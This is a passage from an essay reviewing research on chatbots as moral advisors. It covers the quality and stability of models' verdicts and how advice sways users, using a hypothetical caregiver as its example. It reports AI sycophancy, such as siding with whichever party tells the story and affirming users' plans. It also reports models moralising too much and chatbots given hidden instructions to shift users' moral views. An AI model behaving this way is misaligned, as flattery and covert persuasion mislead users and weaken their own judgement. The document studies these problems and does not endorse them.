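Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the text. In *A moral Turing test*, which used models including GPT-3.5, people often could not tell human justifications from AI ones. They agreed more with the justifications they believed to be human, whoever had written them.

### Advice that is well reasoned

Few researchers have tested language models' moral reasoning directly. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the models' moral competence. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 had the models give justifications, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. In almost all 69 papers, someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts.

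Nadia does not present her problem in that form. She might write four hundred words about the gas, her car insurance, the neighbour and a row with her brother over Christmas, and mention halfway through that her grandmother died on a long ward where hardly anyone had visitors. A good advisor would notice that this may explain the promise.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this ability. They gave short stories to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement and say what further information would help. Lay people did the same tasks. Other lay people then compared two answers at a time and chose the better one for each task. From these choices, the researchers calculated a score β for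 each system, such that

P(A beats B) = e^β(A) / (e^β(A) + e^β(B)),

with the lay people's score set at 0.

The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier research, and no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task. GPT-4o did better on four of the five tasks. For identifying relevant features, its answer would beat the lay answer about 58% of the time (a score of 0.33).

Kilov and colleagues' second experiment used 12 new stories that left out morally loaded words and mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. Three models now did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21 and DeepSeek V3 −0.14. A score of −0.35 means that Claude would beat the lay people only about 41% of the time. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. The other three models matched the lay people, and no system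 stood out at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini was better than the lay people at naming missing information, which is useful in an advisor that can ask for it.

The models' scores may have fallen because the models did worse or because the lay people they were compared with did better. Each score is relative to the lay answers, and different lay people answered the new stories. The researchers also picked the best of several lay answers to each story. The fall therefore does not prove that clutter confused the models.

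The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than lay people on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy does not help with everyday cases, or perhaps the lay judges could not recognise good reasoning. The second explanation would cast doubt on all the scores, because the test relies on ratings. Kilov and colleagues accept that style may have influenced the judges. They suggest that a future study could have a language model rewrite the human answers so that all the answers are in the same style.

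*MoReBench* (2025) relies on experts instead. For 1,000 scenarios, 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning, such as considerations that an answer should mention. They gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each list. A language model then checked which criteria each tested model's reasoning satisfied. The table shows the percentages for four of the 14 models and the average for all 14.

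| Model | Identifying what matters | Clear reasoning | Integrating considerations logically | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high) | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

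The models were much better at avoiding harmful recommendations than at working out how conflicting considerations affect each other. They would be unlikely to suggest anything cruel to Nadia, but they might list her promise, the gas and her daughter's schoolwork without explaining how each affects the others. Claude Opus 4.1 scored low for helpfulness because it tended to recommend a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. Models that did well on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning did not reliably do well here.

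These percentages look worse than they are. Experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning about 30 of the scenarios, in around 500 words each, and it scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of a maximum of 1 on the benchmark's overall scale. The percentages also describe the models' "thinking", the text they produce before answering, while Nadia would read the final answer. For closed models such as GPT-5, they describe only a summary of the thinking. The quality of the thinking was only loosely related to the quality of the final answer.

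### Advice that stays the same

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls consistency an "uncontroversial ethical requirement" and says a reliable advisor must give the same advice on the same issue. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether chatbots do this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judge whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, then changed how the story was told or how the model had to answer.

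| Change | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| None (repeating the same question) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions | 22.5% |
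| Giving no instructions and letting the model answer freely | 55.0% |

Small edits to the wording made no difference beyond the models' ordinary variation. Retelling the story in the third person had a larger effect, changing 27.3% of verdicts. But a version that kept the first person and mainly removed the forum's typical language still changed 21.3%, so much of the effect may come from the story no longer sounding like a post on that forum.

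The format of the answer had the largest effect. When the models could answer freely, the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the answers gave no verdict. Most people let chatbots answer freely, so a test that forces a choice poorly predicts what a chatbot would tell Nadia.

The 55% figure is probably too high, because another language model had to sort the free answers into categories. Two people who did the same sorting agreed on only 66% of answers, although they agreed on 89% when they only had to say whether the narrator was to blame. The sample for the format tests also had equal numbers of each verdict, including the less stable ones, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the rest. But asking for the explanation first and moving the instructions each changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, and neither added moral information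 or required this sorting.

Most of the instability was in close cases. To measure how unsure a model was, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked it the same question 15 times and calculated

NE = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₅ log *p*₅) / log 5,

where each *p* is the share of answers that gave one of the five possible verdicts (including no verdict). NE is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly. Stories with a higher NE were more likely to get a different verdict when the researchers changed the telling.

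A careful user can learn from this instability. If Nadia asks in several fresh conversations and gets different answers, she has some evidence that her case is close and that she should not rely on any one answer. She would learn less from getting the same answer each time, because GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row in 96% of cases, yet changed 17% of its verdicts when the point of view changed. Nadia should therefore vary how she tells the story as well as repeat it.

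Four models designed to reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the format tests.

Other studies disagree about how easily these judgements change. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. But *ABHBench* (2026) found that every model it tested was more stable on moral choices than on other choices, and that the order of the options made no significant difference for most models. Its models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the contrast with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results more likely comes from the tasks than from the models.

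A chatbot's advice can also change when its developer updates it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If Nadia asked again after such an update, the chatbot might now tell her that her family's welfare outweighs her promise, and she could easily think that something she had said caused the change.

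A chatbot's moral advice can become more stable without improving. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue about 156 dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model judged its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the winners. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. Its answers also became more direct, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. Users would have found it a firmer and more consistent advisor, but on the only test with clear right answers, choosing the right moral for a fable, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

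### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, is a kind of instability in which the advice depends on who is asking. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested for it by giving their model each side's account of the same conflict. The model sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases before the training and in 44.0% afterwards. Nadia and her brother could each describe their quarrel to such a model and each be told they were right.

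An advisor should change its view when it hears a good reason, so not every change of mind is sycophantic. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) therefore studied when models give way and when they resist. They gave 78 moral dilemmas to eight models, ranging from GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max. Each model placed its view on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers then applied three kinds of pressure.

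An argument for a different position moved the models 30% to 50% of the way towards it when that position was at most two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was four or more points away. When GPT-4o was falsely told that a position it had not chosen was its own earlier answer, it adopted that position 91% of the time. The rate was 44% when the position was falsely attributed to the user and 17% when it was falsely attributed to another AI. Newer models adopted positions falsely presented as their own much less often, with rates of 12% for GPT-5.4 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

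The last kind was group pressure from three other copies of the same model. The more capable models generally held their position if at least one copy agreed with them. When all three copies disagreed, these models gave way in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5.

The newer models' resistance to false claims is encouraging, but none of these patterns shows that a model responds to good reasons. Wang and Koch point out that a view can be far from the model's own and still be correct. If the chatbot at first strongly favours the care home with the wet beds, Nadia needs it to change its view substantially when she tells it about the inspectors' report. The models in the experiments also chose numbers on a scale, and they may behave differently in an open conversation.

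Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to measure whether models give way in the right direction. They told nine older models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer. They then calculated

A = (rate of correcting wrong answers) / (rate of abandoning right answers).

A model that yields only when it should would have a high A. The average was 1.58 for factual questions but 1.04 for moral ones, which suggests that the models followed good and bad pressure about equally on moral questions. However, before any pressure, their moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3% of the time, about the same as guessing between two options. We would expect an A close to 1 if a model's answers were unrelated to the benchmark's. The result shows that these models often gave way without being offered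 a reason, but it is very weak evidence about whether they could tell good moral pressure from bad.

Conversation can make a model more partial. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave older Llama and Qwen models accounts of social conflicts, either to read or in a simulated conversation with the person who had posted them. The models favoured that person more in conversation, although the evidence was the same. They were more sympathetic to people who defended themselves and more reassuring to people who admitted fault, and in both cases they played down the other party's reaction. This did not necessarily change the final verdict.

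Models do not always judge people more favourably for defending their actions, though. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's stories, a man says he questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

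Developers have tried to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 model is markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A sycophantic chatbot would tell Nadia that whatever she is leaning towards is right, while a moralising one might make her feel guilty about considering a care home.

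### How these failures affect each type of advisor

Any failure in a verdict-giving advisor can affect the verdict. If the chatbot misses the sentence about the ward, Nadia gets an answer that ignores her father's fear, and she may not be able to tell from the answer that anything was missed. Two apps running on the same model could also give her different verdicts because one asks the model for a yes or no and the other lets it write freely. Sycophancy may be the worst failure here, because it would make her own late-night preference look like an independent opinion. She could partly check for it by starting a new conversation and describing the situation as her brother would.

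A principle-applying advisor needs to interpret the user's values the same way each time. *MoReBench* includes 150 scenarios in which models had to reason within a named moral theory. They satisfied about 65% of the criteria for utilitarianism and 66% for Kantian ethics, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. The gaps between models were larger, with Qwen3-235B scoring 74.7% on virtue ethics and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.9%. If Nadia asked what a good daughter would do, the quality of the answer could depend heavily on which chatbot she used.

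A model can also contradict itself when applying a single ethical theory. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) to answer closely related questions from one ethical standpoint. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. A user who has chosen her principles would find such contradictions hard to spot, because each answer could look like a reasonable application of them. Larger models may do much better.

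Sycophancy is harder to define for this type, since it is meant to follow the user's values. It should not, however, change how it applies those values to suit the answer the user wants. With the weights Nadia first typed in, the care home wins only if it scores above 0.6 for keeping her promise. A chatbot might give it 0.7 if she seemed exhausted, on the grounds that she could visit every day, but 0.3 if she sounded guilty. Her mood would then decide the result, even though the chatbot used her weights both times.

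Unstable verdicts matter less in a questioning advisor, because it leaves the verdict to Nadia. Failing to notice what matters is more serious, because the advisor then never asks about it. If it does not ask about her grandmother's death, she may never connect that death with the promise. Sycophancy would make the advisor accept weak answers. When she says that people with dementia always go downhill after a move, it should ask how she knows, but a model whose replies have become more sympathetic over a long conversation might just agree that the decision is painful. Before deciding, Nadia could guard against some of this by asking the chatbot for the strongest objection it has not yet raised to her view.

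## How advice changes what users judge and do

Flaws in a chatbot's advice would matter less if people judged the advice for themselves before following it. Defenders of principle-applying and questioning advisors assume that people do this, and so do defenders of verdict-giving advisors that only recommend. They all say that the user still decides, but this defence works only if people usually weigh the advice. Only Nadia can sign the admission form, so in one sense the decision is hers. But she might sign because she has weighed the advice and agrees with it, or because she is exhausted and the chatbot told her to.

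If users weigh advice for themselves, they should follow it more readily when it comes with good reasons than when it comes with none. They should also have a fair idea of how much it influenced them, and should not simply end up on whichever side it took.

### Advice with and without reasons

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, three researchers repeatedly asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an experiment in which participants read one of these answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push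 a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and the rest were told that it came from a moral advisor.

In the bridge version, 63% of people thought it right to push the stranger after ChatGPT advised it, compared with 25% after ChatGPT advised against it. When the same text was attributed to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice also changed judgements in the switch version, but it did not reverse the majority view there.

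Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure could be roughly accurate even though the advice had a large effect. If ChatGPT's advice can move approval from 25% to 63%, at least 38% of people would answer differently depending on which advice they got. But each of them would have given one of those two answers without any advice, so the advice needs to have changed the judgement of only about 19% of participants. There is better evidence that participants underestimated its influence in what they thought they would have said without it. If they had been able to discount the advice, these answers would have been the same whichever advice they had read, but they differed in every comparison, mostly by about as much as the actual judgements did.

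The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far each answer moved people from the judgements they would have made on their own. The researchers also analysed only 767 of their 1,851 recruits, the 41% who could later identify both the advisor and its advice, so the results describe people who had paid attention to what they read.

The same researchers then asked whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) analysed the answers of 1,269 people to the bridge version. Some participants read a full ChatGPT answer, while others read only its recommendation, with the arguments removed. The table shows how many in each group thought it right to push the stranger.

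| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance. People noticed when the argument was missing, since they rated ChatGPT's advice as less plausible without it (3.29 compared with 3.95, on a scale from 0 to 6), but they followed the advice just as often.

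Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, so they welcome any way out and justify their choice afterwards. As evidence, they report that among people who followed identical advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the advisor less moral authority but found the advice more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor. On this view, people who could not justify their choice by the advisor's authority justified it by the quality of the argument instead. Another possible explanation is that people expect less of a chatbot, so the same text seems better when they think a chatbot wrote it. The published version of the study, *Justification optional*, proposes only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

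In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes and colleagues found a similar pattern with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. In the last of three experiments, 663 people in the United Kingdom judged a dilemma like this, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the dilemma again after reading its advice to take the selfish option. Some read advice with sensible reasons, some read advice with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200, and others read advice with no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma.

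The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. In an earlier experiment with 490 people, some participants first saw AdviceAI give useless advice, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance when members of a group project were not doing their share. They trusted it less than other participants did, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much.

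People therefore seem to check advice for obvious nonsense and accept it if they find none. This would protect Nadia if a chatbot told her to move her father because squirrels had predicted it, but not if it gave her bad advice that sounded sensible.

But these experiments leave open whether reasons make a difference. The bridge dilemma itself mentions the five lives, and people can see without an explanation why $300 is better than $200. A recommendation may have prompted people to return to reasons they already had, in which case they were not purely deferring to it. Neither team isolated the effect of a relevant consideration that the user had overlooked. If a chatbot suggested to Nadia that her father's fear might go back to his mother's death on a lonely ward, that might well influence her more than the words "move him".

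### Comparing advice with no advice

To tell whether advice changes judgements or merely matches them, researchers need to know what people think without it. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) compared 1,814 Japanese adults who received advice with 111 who had answered the same questions without advice in an earlier survey. GPT-4 wrote the advice, which Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert.

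Without advice, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch version and 22.5% in the bridge version. Advice changed people's judgements in the switch version, whoever it seemed to come from, but had no detectable effect in the bridge version. Ikeda suggests that judgements based on strong negative emotions are harder to change.

Ikeda's result conflicts with that of Krügel and colleagues, who chose the bridge version because advice had influenced people strongly in it. The participants in the two studies came from different countries and read different texts. Ikeda also analysed everyone who answered, while Krügel and colleagues excluded people who could not recall the advice. People who skimmed past the advice were unlikely to be influenced by it, but including them would not explain why advice worked in one version and not in the other.

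A dissertation by Wolff (2026), *What Should (A)I Do?*, also casts doubt on how far the bridge result generalises. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice to follow the rule against harming them made people more likely to follow it, but advice to accept the sacrifice had little effect. In twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice influenced people's choices. In another of Wolff's four studies, people who received advice after deciding were much less likely to keep to their decision if the advice opposed it, especially in everyday cases. Throughout, advice from AI and from humans had about the same influence.

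Nadia's problem is more like the everyday cases, so already leaning one way may not protect her from being swayed. But unlike these participants, she has a stake in the outcome and has thought about it for years, both of which might make her harder to sway.

### Advisors with a built-in moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people discuss many dilemmas with a model that always reasons from the same moral theory. The researchers gave one version of GPT-4o utilitarian principles and the other deontological principles, under which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm.

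The researchers used 20 dilemmas to measure how strongly each theory influenced a person's judgements. In ten of them, a harmful act would bring a large benefit, so the theories disagree. In the other ten, the benefit is smaller and both theories reject the act. If *R*ₛ is the share of acts a person rejects when the benefit is small, and *R*ₗ the share they reject when it is large, then the standard formulas are

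*U* = *R*ₛ − *R*ₗ and *D* = *R*ₗ / (1 − *U*).

*U*, the utilitarian inclination, measures how far better outcomes change a person's answers. *D*, the deontological inclination, measures how often the person rejects harm when outcomes do not determine their answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harmful acts with small benefits and five of the ten with large benefits has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If the utilitarian model's advice led them to accept two more of the acts with large benefits, *U* would rise to 0.6 and *D* would fall to 0.75. Measuring the two separately can show when a person starts caring more about outcomes without caring much less about rules.

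In Lyu and colleagues' first study, 124 people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it again, which took about 49 exchanges per person. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The table shows how far apart the two groups were, in standard deviations.

| Inclination | Before | Just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
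| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological (higher in the deontological model's group) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian (higher in the utilitarian model's group) | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Each model strengthened the inclination it was built on and left the other roughly unchanged. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting difference as a sign that people had internalised the models' arguments. That may be too strong, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, and some may have remembered the answers they gave right after the conversation. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether their principles had changed.

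The second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked to the deontological model had a deontological inclination that was 0.77 standard deviations stronger and a utilitarian inclination that was 0.75 weaker. The utilitarian model raised the utilitarian inclination by 0.67. All participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, on subjects such as abortion, assisted dying, compulsory vaccination and gun ownership.

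The deontological model indirectly reduced agreement with ten of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all of them. The utilitarian model had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this difference. Supporting a new policy is an act, while keeping the old one can feel like doing nothing, and people with deontological inclinations object more to harm they cause than to harm they allow. People who judge policies by their outcomes may still disagree about what those outcomes would be.

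The indirect effect is the model's effect on people's deontological inclination multiplied by the link between that inclination and their views on a policy. Random assignment supports only the first number. Religious people, for example, might both reject harm in dilemmas and oppose assisted dying, without either view causing the other. The evidence that the models changed how people judged the dilemmas is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this changed their views on policy.

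If the policy result holds, Nadia might be affected by conversations that had nothing to do with her father. Months of discussing other people's dilemmas with a deontological chatbot could make breaking the promise feel worse than leaving him near the gas cooker, because she would be moving him herself but only allowing an accident to happen. She would probably regard this as her own view, which in a sense it would be.

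### Short conversations with a hidden aim

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines much shorter conversations. In the experiment, 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven participants returned about two weeks later.

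When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for a more lenient view, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of cases people discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

These figures are harder to trust because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, arguing for strictness when a rating was below the midpoint and for leniency when it was above. Unusually high or low ratings tend to be closer to the average the second time anyway, because some of them were extreme by chance. The neutral conversations do not rule this out, since they covered both high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but the evidence would be more convincing if the chatbot had also pushed some people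 away from the middle.

Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. The chatbot's overall effect on these ratings was small at first and had disappeared after two weeks, though its instructions had mentioned only immorality, not punishment. Apparently, people can change their view of how wrong an act is without much change in how severely they think the wrongdoer should be punished.

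Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. The ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, because people can recognise that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

### Advisors that take the user's side

A chatbot can also influence people without having a position of its own. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of replies that take the user's side. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict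 from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

The table shows how ratings differed, on a seven-point scale, between people who got affirming replies and people who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
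| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. Neither the tone nor the label changed the effect on people's judgements. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which may help explain the results.

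People rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some called the model "objective" or "fair" when it had only agreed with them.

Cheng and colleagues did not include neutral replies, because people often read them as approval. The figures therefore measure only the difference between the effects of affirmation and criticism. That difference could come mostly from affirmation making people more stubborn or mostly from criticism making them less so. Also, Reddit users had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones in the live conversations, so some of those participants may have been in the right and owed no apology.

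### A decision with money at stake

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide alone. Of the 572 people in the final sample, about 420 made the decision and the rest served as human advisors.

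On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot 5.8 for rationality and 5.6 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.5 and 4.4 for the human advisors. Myers and Everett had found more trust in human advisors, but their participants read equally polished advice from both kinds of advisor. In this study, the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans. It also shared more facts about the charity and was more likely to give reasons for its recommendations.

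None of this had a clear effect on donations. The average was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The advice may still have had an effect. The chatbot group donated £4.60 less on average than the group without advice, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10, a third of the average donation, to a rise of about £1. Maier and colleagues found only weak evidence that these two groups donated the same amount, and somewhat stronger evidence that the chatbot and the human advisors had the same effect. Still, the study found no shifts like the large ones in the bridge dilemma.

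The chatbot's advice may explain why. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adjusted to what people told it. When it named a sum, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £36. It also affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged a plan.

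### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the advisors in the other experiments pushed people in a chosen direction. Krügel and colleagues selected advice for or against the sacrifice, Lyu and colleagues built models around a theory, and Teng and colleagues gave their chatbot a target. Maier and colleagues only told theirs what the decision was and to stay on topic. An advisor that encourages both generous and cautious people to follow their own inclinations will hardly change the average amount given. In the two groups that received advice, the amount people planned to give before the conversation accounts for about two thirds of the variation in what they gave.

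Cheng and colleagues found large effects with an affirming model that was also accommodating, but they compared it with a critic, while Maier and colleagues compared their model with other people and with no advice. Both results would make sense if criticism changes what people judge and do and agreement mostly does not. Researchers could test this by adding a group without a chatbot to the conflict experiments and a critical advisor to the donation task.

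Having money at stake may also affect how people respond to advice. Changing one's mind about a runaway trolley has no financial consequence, whereas a participant who chooses to give away £20 loses that money if they win the lottery. However, Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest even in a task with real incentives, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. This suggests that the direction of the advice matters more than the payment, though a single example cannot settle it.

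The experiments also measured different things. Most recorded judgements about what is right, which can change without affecting behaviour, as Teng and colleagues' punishment ratings suggest. Voting intentions and letters of apology are closer to action, but writing a letter for researchers is still different from apologising to the person involved.

Advice may also influence people more when their view is unsettled. Most adults have some idea of how much they usually give to charity, but few have a firm opinion about whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save several other people.

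### Which types of advisor these experiments tested

Most of these experiments tested something like a verdict-giving advisor. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested something closer to the principle-applying type. They measured the values of 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots gave advice on each dilemma. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on the competing value. A third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option.

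When asked which chatbot they would consult, people chose the third 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. This suggests that people do not just want to hear their own conclusions repeated, which is encouraging for advisors that apply principles. For new tasks, people turned down all three chatbots 12% of the time when the chatbot would only give advice, but 38% of the time when it would act for them.

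But Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which option people favoured, so the "opposite" recommendation may sometimes have matched what a person wanted to do. For example, someone who values friendship above achievement may still want to skip the party. The main results also concern which advisor people would choose, not whether its advice changed what they thought.

| Experiments | What the advisor did | Nearest type | Comparison |
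| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krügel and colleagues, Landes and colleagues | Recommended one option in a prepared text | Verdict-giving | Different advice |
| Ikeda, Wolff | Recommended one option in a prepared text | Verdict-giving | Different advice and no advice |
| Lyu and colleagues | Argued from a theory that the user had not chosen | Verdict-giving | The rival theory and, in the second study, no chatbot |
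| Teng and colleagues | Argued for a stricter or more lenient view without disclosing its aim | Verdict-giving, in secret | A neutral chatbot |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirmed or criticised what the user had done | Verdict-giving; the affirming version also resembles a principle-applying advisor that has become an echo chamber | The opposite response |
| Maier and colleagues | Gave facts and suggestions and usually supported the user's plan | Mixed, like an ordinary chatbot | A human advisor and no advice |
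| Park and colleagues | Argued from or against the user's measured values | Principle-applying | Other versions of the same advisor |

None of these experiments tested a questioning advisor. The trials of Socratic dialogue did, but they compared it with activities such as writing and grammar correction, and Rahman and colleagues compared their "thinking partner" with a non-interactive text. No experiment has randomly divided people facing the same decision among four conditions: a verdict-giving advisor, a principle-applying advisor, a questioning advisor and no advisor. There is therefore no direct evidence that people who answer questions retain more control over their judgement than people who receive a verdict.

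Good advice should also change people's judgements, so such an experiment would have to measure more than how far people moved. Researchers could plant a mistake in some of the conversations, such as a false claim about what a donation would achieve, and count how many people caught it. Doing this to someone in Nadia's position would be unethical, but researchers could do it in a task like the one with the £97 and correct the mistake afterwards. If Lara and Deckers are right, people who had to defend their own reasoning should catch more mistakes than people who received a recommendation. If a mistake misleads just as many people when it is part of a question, leaving the verdict to users protects them less than one would expect from the design.

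## Whether relying on advice weakens moral skill

Catching a planted mistake takes skill, and people who hand most of their moral questions to an advisor may gradually lose it. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, Green defines moral deskilling as the loss of moral decision-making skill due to lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The experiments on moral advice followed people for a few weeks at most, but a skill could take years to fade.

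### Vallor's argument

Vallor's argument has three steps:

1. People gain and keep moral skill by practising it.
2. Someone who relies on an advisor gets less practice.
3. Over time, that person therefore becomes less skilled.

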